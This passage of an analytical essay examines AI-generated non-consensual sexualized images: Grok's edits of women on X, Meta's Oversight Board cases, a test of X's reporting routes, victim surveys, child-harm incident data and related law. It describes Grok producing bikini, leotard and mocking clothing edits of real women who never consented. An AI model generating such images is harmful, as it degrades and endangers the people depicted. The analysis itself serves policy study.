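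Weak safeguards probably explain most of the scale. They also explain some of what remained after January. X said it had blocked edits that replace someone's clothes with swimwear, yet about 80 of the Delft cases involved such edits. Many of the other outfits were revealing enough for the rule to cover them too. In those cases X had a suitable category and failed to apply it.

The categories still affected which pictures got through. While Grok's account mainly refused nudity, users asked for tiny or translucent bikinis, and when it began to ignore requests for bikinis, it still supplied leotards. Stricter enforcement of the original limit would have stopped more nude pictures, but not the one of Yukari in a bikini. A broader category such as ChatGPT's, which covers any sexualized clothing on a real person, would have protected her, but Grok would also have had to refuse creators who wanted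 to advertise themselves. No rule about revealing or sexualized clothing, however well enforced, would have covered the saris and hijabs that users had Grok put on women to mock them.

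## Platform moderation: how Meta and X handle reports of non-consensual images

The women whose photographs Grok edited could complain only once the pictures were public. Moderators can learn from a complaint that the person depicted did not agree, which no image filter can detect. But a company has to decide whose complaints to believe. Its moderators accept only certain kinds of evidence that a person did not agree, called signals of non-consent, and they may not act on a true complaint that lacks them.

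### A friend's report

In February 2026, the Oversight Board's *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* announced case 2026-021-IG-RA, an appeal by someone who had reported an Instagram post. Meta had limited the post, an eight-second video from September 2025, to adults instead of removing it. The video shows a woman adjusting her tight dress and moving her body, with her underwear visible in a few frames.

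According to the Oversight Board, Meta missed several chances to examine it:

- The next day, an automated system that looks for potentially harmful posts likely to go viral picked out the video, but Meta did not prioritize it for human review.
- A few days later, two users reported the video as pornography. Nobody reviewed their reports.
- One of them appealed to Meta, and nobody reviewed the appeal either.

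This user then told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account, but the person who posted the video was still making sexualized material from her image. When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists finally watched the video, found no violation and set the age limit.

In criticizing the age limit, the Integrity Institute assumed that the user had told Meta about the impersonation. The Board's account, which is slightly more favorable to Meta, describes the original reports as complaints about pornography and mentions the impersonation only in the appeal to the Board. The reporting category may therefore have obscured the impersonation, the most important fact, since a moderator who opens a complaint about pornography will probably check how much of the body is visible.

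### Three policies and two meanings of "near nude"

Meta tested the video against three of its Community Standards, the rules for what people may post on its platforms:

| Policy | Relevant rule | "Near nude" | Must there be a sign of non-consent? | Meta's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity | No nudity; adults only if the crotch, buttocks or breasts are the focus | Narrow meaning | No | Adults only |
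| Bullying and Harassment | No "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" | Narrow meaning | No | No violation |
| Adult Sexual Exploitation | No non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Broad meaning | Yes | No violation |

In the narrow sense, a person is near nude if the genitals, buttocks or female nipples are partly visible behind an object, a digital overlay or see-through clothing. The woman in her underwear was not near nude in this sense. The broad sense also includes other signs, such as lingerie worn in a private setting, and Meta agreed that the video met this broader definition.

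Meta told the Oversight Board that it keeps the narrow meaning in its nudity policy to avoid removing harmless posts. It uses the broad meaning for NCII because abusers often share pictures of people in their underwear at home, which the narrow meaning would miss. This is a sensible way to fit a content category to the harm it is meant to prevent.

Meta's reason for keeping the narrow meaning of "near nude" in its bullying policy is weaker. Meta argued that sexualized photoshop is derogatory in itself, whereas non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) typically shows real people in private moments. But it had extended its NCII rule to AI-generated images in October 2025, so the same fake can now fall under both policies and count as "near nude" under only one.

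The NCII rule has three conditions:

- The image is non-commercial and comes from a private setting.
- The person is nude or near nude, is engaged in sexual activity or is in a sexually suggestive pose.
- A signal shows that the person did not consent to the sharing.

Meta acknowledged that the video would have broken this rule if the woman had reported it herself. Her report would not have changed the video (*x* in the earlier formal argument), but it would have given Meta information about *z*.

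The private-setting condition is hard to apply to AI-generated material, which nobody filmed anywhere. The Board went by where the video appeared to take place. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a study of how seven platforms handle reports, points out that wording like that of the non-commercial condition leaves unclear whether people in commercial pictures can later withdraw their consent. The professional model in the swimwear example might want to do that if the shop's pictures of her began to circulate elsewhere.

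It is also unclear whether the colleague's swimwear picture would count as near nude. Meta's explanation mentions lingerie and "other intimate apparel" in private settings, which may not include a bikini on a beach. Her report might be more likely to succeed under Meta's bullying rule against unwanted manipulated images, which do not have to be sexual. Meta enforces that rule only if the person depicted reports the image.

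### Whose word counts

Meta accepts these signals of non-consent for NCII:

- A vengeful context, such as a caption, comment or page title. Meta told the Board that it also looks for a "sensationalist" presentation.
- An independent source, such as a police record, a media report or a representative of the victim.
- A report from the person depicted, or from someone with the same name.

Friends are not on the list. Meta said that it does not rely on friends' reports at scale because it cannot check whether a friend has permission to speak for the person. It worries about false claims against pictures that adults chose to share. For example, a jealous former partner could pose as a performer's friend and try to have her work removed.

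The Board believes that people who aren't public figures can in practice show non-consent only by reporting the picture themselves. Journalists are unlikely to cover a leak of an unknown woman's pictures, and to get a police record she must file a complaint and wait for the police to act. The woman in the video, whose case the Board lists under Colombia, Mexico and Peru, had no Instagram account she could use to watch for new posts. Harlan and colleagues found that Meta offers a reporting form that does not require an account, but the Board noted that a specialized form for intimate images was available only to residents of Texas and Florida.

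Meta said it had no sign the woman was real, basing this on the lack of a report from her. The Board rightly objected to this inference. A real woman might fail to report a video because she has never seen it, has left the platform or is afraid of the person who posted it.

Meta accepts weaker evidence under some other rules. To judge whether sexual contact is unwanted, it considers whether the recipient expressed discomfort, asked the other person to stop or blocked them. It also lets third parties report accounts that impersonate someone. It does not accept such third-party reports for single posts, because people often post photographs of their friends without meaning to deceive anybody. So the friend could have reported a fake profile in the woman's name, but a report about a fake video of her did not count as a signal.

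### Non-consensual by default

The Board overturned Meta's decision on June 23, 2026, finding that the video met all three conditions for NCII. It found consent lacking because AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default", so moderators should presume that a real woman shown in a fabricated sexualized video did not agree to it.

This presumption does not help a moderator decide whether the video shows a real woman. For that, the Board would look at captions, comments, page titles and better reports from users. If these contain no sign of a real person and the poster has disclosed using AI, a moderator may conclude that the person is invented, so the writer's character could stay online. In the Instagram case, the Board relied on the friend's statement that the woman was real.

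The Board considered removal necessary because an age limit would not stop the video from circulating. An AI label would not be enough either, since sharing and viewing the video causes harm even when people know it is fake.

It made three new recommendations:

- Meta should add a signal of non-consent for posts whose context shows that they are AI-generated sexualized impersonations of real people.
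- Users should be able to designate "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, that can report NCII on their behalf.
- Reporting and appeal forms everywhere should have a separate category for AI-generated sexualized impersonation.

The third would have let the friend say from the start what was wrong with the video. Connected accounts would probably not have helped, because the woman would have had to designate a friend from her own account, which she had closed. Some Board members noticed this gap and wanted Meta to consider reports from any account holder who recognizes a person without an account.

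The Board also considered a feature that would match users' faces against new posts, but rejected it because facial recognition raises serious problems of privacy, surveillance and bias. It repeated an earlier call for content credentials, data attached to a file that record how it was made or edited. The video carried no AI label because the poster had not disclosed the use of AI and Meta was not yet detecting such data in videos at scale. Credentials could have shown that the video was artificial, but not whether the woman had agreed to it.

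### Meta's reply

Meta has to obey the Oversight Board's decision about the post, but it only has to respond to the recommendations. In its reply, updated on September 22, 2026, Meta marks all three as "assessing feasibility", although it says the new signal is not "operationally feasible" for its NCII policy.

Meta's main objection is that AI-generated near nudity is not always non-consensual. A woman might share an AI image of herself in an affirming way, and Meta thinks an age limit would then be more proportionate than removal. This objection only partly applies, because the Board proposed a signal for impersonation of real people, not for every AI image, and a woman who posts a picture of herself is not impersonating anyone. But moderators may not be able to tell that the account is hers, especially if she uses a stage name, so they would probably remove some images wrongly.

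On connected accounts, Meta replied that it would need to verify at scale that a person had permission to report for somebody else. Otherwise, people could falsely report consensual material as non-consensual. This concern is more convincing for strangers than for friends whom a user has designated in her settings, because designating them would give them permission. Meta would still have to trust the friend to recognize her, but it already acts on reports from people who merely share the name of the person depicted, which is not strong proof of identity.

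The strength of the objection depends on what share of third-party reports are false, and Meta gave no figure in its reply. Meta's caution would be much easier to justify if most reports were malicious, but if nine in ten were genuine, ignoring them all would leave nine abusive pictures online for every consensual one it protected.

Harlan and colleagues suggest that a platform remove a picture as soon as someone attests that it shows them without their consent, investigate afterwards, and restore the picture if the claim proves false. This would make mistakes less harmful, because the platform can undo a wrongful removal but cannot make people forget an abusive picture or delete their own copies. The proposal depends on a good appeal process, because a performer whose enemies report every post could otherwise spend much of her time getting her own pictures back.

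### "Derogatory" or "non-consensual"

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) first proposed a presumption of this kind. The decision concerned two AI-generated nudes, one of which resembled an Indian public figure and came from an Instagram account devoted to AI images of Indian women. A user reported that image as pornography, but Meta automatically closed the report when nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, and then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case.

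The other image, posted in a Facebook group for AI creations, showed an American public figure being groped. Meta removed it automatically because specialists had already reviewed an identical picture and added it to a matching bank, a database Meta uses to find other copies. Meta had relied on media reports when it added the American image to the bank, and said there had been no such reports about the Indian one. The Board worried about how this reliance on media reports would affect victims who get no coverage.

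Both images broke the rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop". Meta defined this as manipulated images sexualized in ways the target would probably not want and so would find derogatory, which made the rule partly about consent already. The Board argued that replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" would make this clearer to users. Some people post such pictures to gain followers or earn money, and the person who posted the American image said it was meant to entertain. Someone with that kind of motive might not consider the picture derogatory, but could still understand that its subject had not agreed to it.

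The Board made four recommendations. Nearly two years later, its 2026 decision reported limited progress:

| 2024 recommendation | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Move the rule from the bullying policy to the sexual exploitation policy | At first assessed feasibility; later added AI-generated images to the NCII rule and considered the recommendation implemented, but the Board disagrees |
| Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" | Is considering ways to clarify the policy, but does not expect to make this change |
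| Replace "photoshop" with a broader term | Is still updating the wording |
| Treat AI generation or manipulation as a signal of non-consent, even if the image is commercial or not from a private setting | Has not added the signal |

In its original response to the first recommendation, Meta said it would consider how its sexual exploitation policy could better capture harmful manipulated media. The resulting change extended the NCII rule to AI images but kept the requirement for a signal of non-consent. One part of that rule also became narrower, because an image had to be non-commercial or come from a private setting in the version the Board quoted in 2024 but must meet both conditions in the 2026 version.

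Replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" would describe the harm better but could make the rule harder to enforce. Under the bullying policy, Meta removes derogatory sexualized photoshop without any evidence about what the target wanted. If it moved the rule to the exploitation policy and required the usual signals of non-consent, an explicit fake that it now removes might stay up until the victim found it. The Board's fourth recommendation would have avoided this problem by counting AI manipulation itself as a signal.

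The Board acknowledged in 2024 that its presumption would sometimes lead Meta to remove a consensual image, but decided that the harm to victims justified this. Its 2026 recommendation is narrower because it requires signs that the image impersonates a real person, though the Board still thinks the broader version would work better.

### Two ways to report a picture to X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Florida International University tested directly whether X acts on a complaint from the person depicted. They used AI to make five realistic pictures of women who did not exist, each nude from the waist up with her face visible. They checked the faces with facial recognition software and reverse image searches to avoid using a picture that resembled a real person.

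Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts. The researchers then used accounts in the women's names to report the posts. They reported 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity, writing, "This is a photo of me. I do not consent to it being posted." They reported the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that requires platforms to promptly remove infringing material after a valid notice. In those reports, the supposed woman claimed to own the copyright and objected to the posting.

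| | Copyright | Non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Posting accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The fastest removal took about 13 hours and the slowest under 25. X's policy required it to permanently suspend anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity, but the five accounts reported for it received neither a suspension nor a message.

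Even with no removals from 25 reports, the true removal rate could be as high as about 11%, assuming X handled the reports independently. That assumption is doubtful because the reports concerned the same five pictures and arrived within two days. Still, the difference between the two routes is far too large to be chance.

The reason for the difference is less clear. The copyright reports had to be more detailed, because X asked for more information when the researchers tried a short version in a pretest. The posts also looked like ordinary pornography, which X allows if it is consensual, and carried hashtags such as "#porn". A moderator may have doubted that an account with no profile picture belonged to the woman shown.

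Doubts about identity cannot fully explain why X removed pictures on unverified claims of ownership but not on unverified claims of non-consent. The copyright claims came from the same reporting accounts, with random addresses and made-up jobs, and X accepted all of them. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law behind the copyright claims, which seems the most likely explanation. However, they tested only X, and all the pictures were of young white women, so the results may not apply to other platforms or victims.

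Copyright is a poor substitute for a rule about consent because it normally belongs to the photographer. A woman may own a selfie but not a picture someone else took. The colleague probably does not own her staff portrait, and is even less likely to own the swimwear edit. A copyright complaint can also be dangerous, because X gives the reporter's full name and street address to the user who posted the picture. A woman hiding from a violent former husband might have to give him her new address to get a picture removed.

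### What has changed at X

Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. Harlan and colleagues went through X's reporting process between February and May and found a new option for a "US Take It Down Act Report". The person reporting can describe what happened in their own words.

X had not updated its policy on intimate media since 2021, and the policy still referred to pictures that someone took, or appeared to have taken, without consent. Li and colleagues read it as covering sexual deepfakes, while Harlan and colleagues found no explicit mention of AI-generated images. X promised to notify people after "a few days" and did not refer them to any support organization. During the review, it hid reported posts from the person who had reported them but left them visible to everyone else.

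The audit predates the new option, so the removal rate of zero it found may no longer apply. Li expects the law to help, arguing in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan article, that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own stated policies. But Li warns that rapid removals could take down other material, and that victims must still find the pictures, document them and report them again when they reappear.

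### Before and after publication

Meta's signals of non-consent include a vengeful caption, a press report of a leak, and a complaint from the person depicted. These are hard to use when someone asks an AI system for a picture, because the picture does not exist yet.

The Board's presumption would be easier to apply when an image is generated. An image generator could refuse to sexualize any recognizable real person, as ChatGPT did in Bloomberg's test. But this would probably cause more mistakes, because a generator would have to apply the presumption to every request, including those from shoppers editing their own photographs. After publication, moderators could apply it mainly to posts that someone has linked to a real victim, and a larger share of those are likely to be abusive.

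People can still see an image while a report is pending. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so even the copyright reports, which took 20.3 hours on average, might not have prevented much of the harm from a popular post. They also found in a pretest that reporting one copy of an image did not lead X to remove another, even when the same account had posted both.

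StopNCII.org, a service that Meta supports, lets people create a digital fingerprint of an intimate picture so that participating platforms can detect copies without the victim having to report every post. But the victim needs to have the picture, and Li and colleagues warn that edited versions can escape detection. Somebody with an image generator can also make a new picture from the same photograph each time a platform removes the last one.

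Moderation after publication does nothing about a picture that its maker keeps private. WITNESS, a human rights organization, argues that the violation occurs when someone creates the picture, in which case even immediate removal comes too late. If the only harm is to reputation, removal is a better remedy, provided it happens before many people see the picture.

Grok's account on X published images as soon as it generated them, as Fontana and colleagues point out. A check at generation was therefore also the last chance to stop a picture from reaching an audience. X had more information for that check than a separate image generator would have had, because it knew which account had posted the original photograph and which account wanted to change it. If the accounts differed, that was some evidence that the woman in the photograph had not asked for the edit, although she might have agreed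 to it elsewhere. X had stronger evidence in the case of Mikomi, the costume performer, because she had refused consent in a public post.

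## Surveys and incident records: harm to people who never used the system

Meta and the Oversight Board disagree about what moderators should presume, but both treat a woman's consent to a sexualized picture as important. Surveys can show whether the public agrees, and whether people object more to what a picture shows or to someone making it without permission.

### What people say they would object to

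In *Violation of my body* (2024), Brigham and colleagues asked 315 US adults about scenarios in which someone used AI to make a fake of them without their consent. The 18 scenarios differed in what the fake showed the respondent doing, who had made it and why. Respondents judged separately whether it was acceptable to create, share and seek out the fake.

Respondents were far less willing to accept a fake that showed them in a sexual act than one that showed them doing something else. Nobody in the scenarios had consented, so missing consent cannot explain this difference. A company that treats sexual fakes more strictly than other fakes is making a distinction that ordinary people also make.

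Still, respondents strongly opposed non-consensual fakes in general. They objected to sharing them even more than to creating them, while some found seeking them out more acceptable. All three acts can involve the same file, which a classifier would label the same way each time. Answers also varied with the creator's relationship to the respondent, which a picture usually doesn't show either.

The scenarios alone can't show how much of the objection was due to a lack of consent, because none of them included a fake that the respondent had agreed to.

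In *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) asked 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about hypothetical cases of AI-generated sexual images. Respondents strongly condemned making such images, but they thought it worse to target an intimate partner than a celebrity, and less bad to make an image for personal use than for distribution. A classifier might recognize a celebrity, but it could not distinguish a user's partner from a stranger.

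Answers about hypothetical cases don't reliably predict harm. Someone who objects to a scenario in a questionnaire might be little bothered if it happened to her, or might be hurt far more than she expected. Many of the people Henry, Beard and Given surveyed also knew little about the technology, and may have pictured cruder images than current generators can make.

### What victims report

Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, asked people about their own experiences. In mid-2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults for them in ten countries: Australia, Mexico, South Korea, the United States and six in Europe. Of these adults, 22.6% said that since turning 18 they had experienced at least one of five kinds of abuse:

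| What someone did without permission | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them | 14.5% |
| Photographed or filmed them nude or in a sexual way | 14.2% |
| Sent, posted or showed such an image | 12.3% |
| Stole such an image from a device or account | 9.7% |
| Digitally altered an image to make them look nude or sexual | 8.0% |

Every image in this survey was nude or sexual, so a filter for sexual content would treat them all alike, but the harm victims reported varied. About 61% reported at least one harm, most often to their mental health (33%), while others said the experience had hardly affected them. Because the survey included no tamer images, it cannot show whether people suffer less from those.

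Several of those others gave the same reason, that nobody else had seen the pictures. A Dutch woman wrote that a man had kept all the footage to himself, so she didn't think it was a problem that he still had it. Such answers support the view that a private picture does harm only if it spreads. But a Polish woman was "terrified" that more people would see the material, so the risk of it spreading can do harm by itself.

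It is hard to tell how common indifference is. About 200 of the 3,189 victims reported no impact in written answers, which made up 74% of the 274 answers that the researchers coded under "other" harms. The questionnaire had no box for "no impact", which may have led indifferent people to write a comment.

A man in Mexico said he lost a relationship because someone implied that a photograph of him was recent. His partner seems to have cared more about when the photograph was taken than about how much it showed, and a viewer may not be able to tell the date from the photograph.

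Men and women reported abuse at almost the same rate (22.7% and 22.3%), but the consequences differed. Women were 1.69 times as likely to report harm to their mental health and twice as likely to say that the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. Men were more likely to find the experience funny or flattering. One Australian man said he and the others were "army boys who were having a laugh". A sexual content category would apply equally to the soldiers' pictures and a vengeful former husband's.

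In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, more men (9.4%) than women (6.6%) said that someone had altered an image of them, although women greatly outnumber men in published fakes. The Oversight Board cites a 2023 report by the company Security Hero that 99% of deepfake videos online targeted women, and about four fifths of the targets in the Delft study of Grok looked feminine. But the survey counted people, so a woman who appears in a thousand fakes counts once. Its question also covered any digital alteration, including a crude joke among friends.

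The wording of the question may greatly affect the reported rate. *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024) used other questions from the same survey, and only 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims of synthetic intimate imagery, compared with the 8.0% who reported a digitally altered picture. Neither figure is a good guide to current rates, since image editing has become far easier since 2023.

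The survey also misses victims who don't know they are victims. If someone edited a photo of the colleague from the staff directory to show her in swimwear and kept quiet about it, she would answer in good faith that nothing had happened. Surveys can't measure how many people are in her position, and victims who do know often keep it to themselves. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% had neither reported the abuse nor told anyone.

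Interviews give a better idea of how the harm develops. For *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’*, McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand about the non-consensual taking or sharing of nude or sexual images. They describe five connected harms: social rupture, constancy, existential threat, isolation and constrained liberty. "Social rupture" means victims divide their lives into before and after the abuse. "Constancy" means the harm continues, which makes recovery harder.

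The interviews cannot show how common such severe effects are. Rackley, Gavey and colleagues, from the same research team, acknowledge that the abuse may have little impact on some people's lives.

### Pictures that are ordinary in one place and dangerous in another

The survey and the interviews with victims cover only nude, sexual or intimate pictures, so they miss harm from other kinds. For example, someone could use AI to make a picture of a woman, fully clothed, sitting at a café table with several men. The picture would be unremarkable in much of the world, but it could put her life in danger if her family believes that a woman disgraces them by spending time with unrelated men.

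A filter for nudity or sexual content would pass the café picture, whose danger depends on who is in it and who will see it. Widening the category would not help much, because a rule strict enough to block this picture would also block ordinary photographs of friends at lunch.

Public comments urged the Oversight Board to consider such cultural differences in the Instagram case it decided in June 2026. The Board received 13 comments, including two from Central and South Asia. In one, the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organization that runs a helpline, described several cases of AI-generated abuse. Some involved Pakistani women living in Italy and the United Kingdom who later died in honor killings, either there or after being forced to travel to Pakistan.

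The Board's summary does not describe the pictures or specify whether they led to the killings, so the cases do not prove that a picture like the café one has led to a woman's death. They do suggest that such abuse can be far more dangerous for some women than for others. They also count against adjusting the definition of "intimate" country by country, because a company that used the norms of the place where a woman lives would have applied Italian or British norms to these women.

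The experts the Board consulted wanted Meta to treat sexualized impersonation as a matter of consent, not just adult nudity. That would help the woman in the Instagram video but not the woman at the café table, whose picture isn't sexualized. Meta's rule on unwanted manipulated images might cover her picture, but only if she reported it herself, and her family could well see it before then.

Survey evidence may be scarcest where this problem is worst. Umbach and colleagues excluded countries where answering such detailed questions might be dangerous, or where they could not refer people to local support. This was responsible, but it means their results from ten countries probably understate how much the consequences of a picture vary around the world.

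### What incident records show about children

Incident databases collect news reports, lawsuits and official actions about harm involving AI, so they do not depend on victims answering surveys. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

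Two members of the team independently coded the incidents that remained after a pilot round, and then settled their disagreements. Each incident could have one code for harm to an individual child, one for wider harm to society and one for the main way in which the system or its use had failed. The individual harms were:

| Harm to the individual child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Depiction, dignity and social identity | 475 |
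| Psychological harm | 409 |
| Loss of autonomy | 135 |
| Physical harm and health | 85 |
| Privacy and security | 75 |
| Other categories | 40 |
| Not enough information to assign one | 112 |

The depiction and dignity category accounts for 36% of all incidents, or 39% of those with an individual harm code. Within the category, 94% of cases are sexual, with 316 concerning sexualization and 131 concerning sexual exploitation.

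The codebook also had codes for defamation, stigmatization and impersonation of an individual child, but the coders never used them. This is only limited evidence that sexual content accounts for nearly all the harm from depicting children, which would support using content categories. Each incident got only one individual harm code, so if a boy made a nude fake of a classmate and also used it to impersonate her, the coders could easily have recorded only the sexualization. Non-sexual fakes may also be less likely to reach the news, though one reported case involved a chatbot imitating a teenager who had recently died.

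The 475 incidents are not a count of absent third parties either. In 17 of them the harm was exposure to toxic content, which can happen to a child who is using the system. Others concern AI-generated abuse images that may not show any identifiable child. Jiao and colleagues did not record whether the harmed child was a user, so nobody can calculate from these data what share of the children never used the system. They recommend that future studies record this. The study is also weak evidence about consent, because a sexual picture of a child is wrong whether or not the child consented.

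The coding is only reasonably reliable. In a random sample of 150 incidents, agreement before discussion was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, below the 0.80 researchers usually want for firm conclusions. It is therefore safer to say that depiction and psychological harm are both common than to say which is more common.

A bigger problem is that the databases rely mostly on English-language sources, and journalists are more likely to cover a school scandal than a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot. The number of recorded incidents rose sharply after 2022, which could reflect more harm, more coverage or both. The records also contain no accounts from children themselves.

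Later news about an old event can create a new entry too. The OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025) records a penalty for pictures that Spanish boys made in 2023. Its summary, which the monitor marks as AI-generated, says that the data protection agency fined "those responsible", but *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors*, a Reuters report by Calero, says that the agency fined one person. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates but warn that repositories may still record related events separately.

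### Almendralejo

Those pictures came from Almendralejo, a town of 30,000 people in southwestern Spain, and Jiao and colleagues use the case to illustrate their method. *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?*, by the legal scholar Sánchez Benítez (2025), describes the facts the court established. In August or September 2023, a group of boys copied photographs of 20 girls, aged 11 to 15, from the girls' social media profiles. They used at least two AI apps to combine the girls' faces with naked bodies, and shared the results in two WhatsApp groups.

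One of the girls reportedly swore to her parents that she had done nothing. Scottish Legal News' *Spain* quotes a mother as saying that many of the girls had anxiety attacks and kept silent because they were afraid people would blame them. In June 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz gave 15 boys a year's probation, with lessons on sexuality, equality and the responsible use of technology.

Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as sexualization rather than psychological harm because it came from how the boys had depicted the girls to others, not from anything the girls had done with the app. The girls had never used the app, so parental controls on their phones, in-app warnings and time limits would not have helped them. Neither would the crisis messages and session limits that might protect a lonely teenager from a chatbot.

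Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls conditioned on the user "cannot reach this case". That is slightly overstated, because the users were also minors. A reliable age check might have kept these boys out of the apps, and Jiao and colleagues recommend turning off realistic editing of real people for minors. But the check would have protected the girls only because the boys happened to be underage. An adult could have passed it and made the same pictures.

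They also recommend that any system able to edit pictures of real people verify that the person shown has consented. In Almendralejo, a ban on nudity would have been enough, since every picture was a nude, and no one would have had to contact the girls. Consent checks would add more protection where the result is less explicit, as with the swimwear edit. But either measure works only if the provider is willing to enforce it. The boys used apps that Jiao and colleagues describe as "nudification" tools, and companies that sell such tools have little reason to check for consent.

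## Law: obscenity, consent, reputation and likeness

Sellers of "nudification" tools have little commercial reason to check for consent. Legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have recently tried to give them a legal reason. They could draw on two legal traditions. Obscenity law judges a work by its content, while privacy, defamation and likeness laws protect a particular person, sometimes against material that isn't indecent.

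### Obscenity and sexual images of children

In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court set out the test for obscenity that American courts still use. A work is obscene if it meets three conditions:

- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
- It shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that a state law specifically defines.
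- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Consent is not part of this test. A film can be obscene even if its performers agreed to make it. A stolen nude photograph is often not obscene, because the Court held a year later, in *Jenkins v. Georgia*, that nudity alone is not enough. The colleague's swimwear picture would clearly not be obscene under this test.

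*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a bookseller who had sold sexual films of young boys. New York banned the distribution of such films whether or not they were obscene, and the Court upheld the ban. It reasoned that whether a film appeals to prurient interest has no connection with whether making it harmed a child. It added that the film is a lasting record of the abuse and its circulation harms the child further.

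The same reasoning led to the opposite result in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court struck down Congress's ban on images that only appeared to show minors in sexual conduct, including computer-generated images and pictures of young-looking adults, because producing them involved no crime and created no victims. Nobody had challenged a separate ban on turning innocent photographs of real children into sexual ones, and the Court left it in place. It remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children and are therefore closer to the films in *Ferber*.

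Two pictures that look alike can therefore differ in legal status if only one shows a real child. Content still matters, because both bans applied only to sexual material. In 2003, Congress responded to *Ashcroft* with a law against obscene images of child abuse, which applies even if the child does not exist.

The rules on private possession differ in a similar way. Under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), adults may keep obscene material at home, but *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) lets states punish people for keeping sexual images of real children. Obscene material kept in private offends nobody, but a child shown in a sexual image has an interest in having it destroyed even if only one person sees it.

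### Two courts on intimate images of adults

For adults, consent usually decides whether sharing an intimate picture is lawful. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, note that 48 US states had laws against image-based sexual abuse by 2023. Defendants have argued that these laws restrict speech because of its content. If a court agrees, it normally applies strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces an easier test.

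In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court reviewed the state's law against sharing private sexual images without consent under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass than strict scrutiny. Bethany Austin had found a neighbor's nude pictures in her fiancé's messages, which appeared on her tablet through a shared account. After the engagement ended, she sent his family a letter explaining why and enclosed some of the pictures. The court treated the law as a content-neutral privacy rule because sharing the same picture would have been legal if the neighbor had consented. Two justices dissented, arguing that a law limited to sexual images depends on content.

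Like the dissenters, the Vermont Supreme Court treated its state's law as a restriction based on content in *State v. VanBuren*, but it still upheld the law in 2018. Prosecutors said that Rebekah VanBuren got into a man's Facebook account and posted nude pictures that another woman had sent him. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the law narrow enough, partly because it covered only people who meant to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person shown. A year later, the court dismissed the charge because prosecutors had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect privacy for pictures she had sent to a man with whom she had no relationship.

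Each choice affects whom a legislature can protect. Under the Illinois approach, a state can punish people who share a picture without consent, whatever their motive. The Vermont approach favors laws with more conditions, which may let people who post pictures for money or to amuse friends escape punishment. The Oversight Board raised a similar concern about Meta's use of the word "derogatory".

Both courts were partly right, because these laws cover a category of content and use consent to decide which pictures in that category people may share. But neither case involved a fake. The Illinois court's argument relied on how someone had obtained a private picture, and a fake was never private. A law against fakes may therefore have to pass the stricter test.

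### What the new laws count as intimate

The newest laws all combine a consent test with a content test, but they draw the lines in different places:

| | United States | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Publishing online; failing to remove | Sharing, creating or requesting; making or supplying generators | Supplying or using AI systems |
| Consent test | For fakes, no voluntary, affirmative authorization | No consent and no reasonable belief in it | No explicit consent to that particular output |
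| Content test | Uncovered intimate parts, sexual fluids, sexually explicit conduct | Sexual acts, exposed intimate parts, using the toilet | Realistic exposed intimate parts, sexually explicit activity |
| Swimwear | Normally no | Normally no | Normally no |
| Underwear | Normally no | Yes, unless of a kind ordinarily seen in public | No, if it covers the intimate parts |
| See-through clothing | Unclear | Yes, with the same exception | Probably, if intimate parts are visible |
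| In force | Offences May 2025; removal duty May 2026 | Sharing January 2024; creating February 2026; generators June 2026 | Set for December 2, 2026 |

None of these laws clearly covers the colleague's swimwear picture or the ordinary bikini edits that users requested from Grok. Edits showing the smallest "dental-floss" bikinis come closer to being covered in England and the EU, because both definitions include exposed buttocks.

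#### United States

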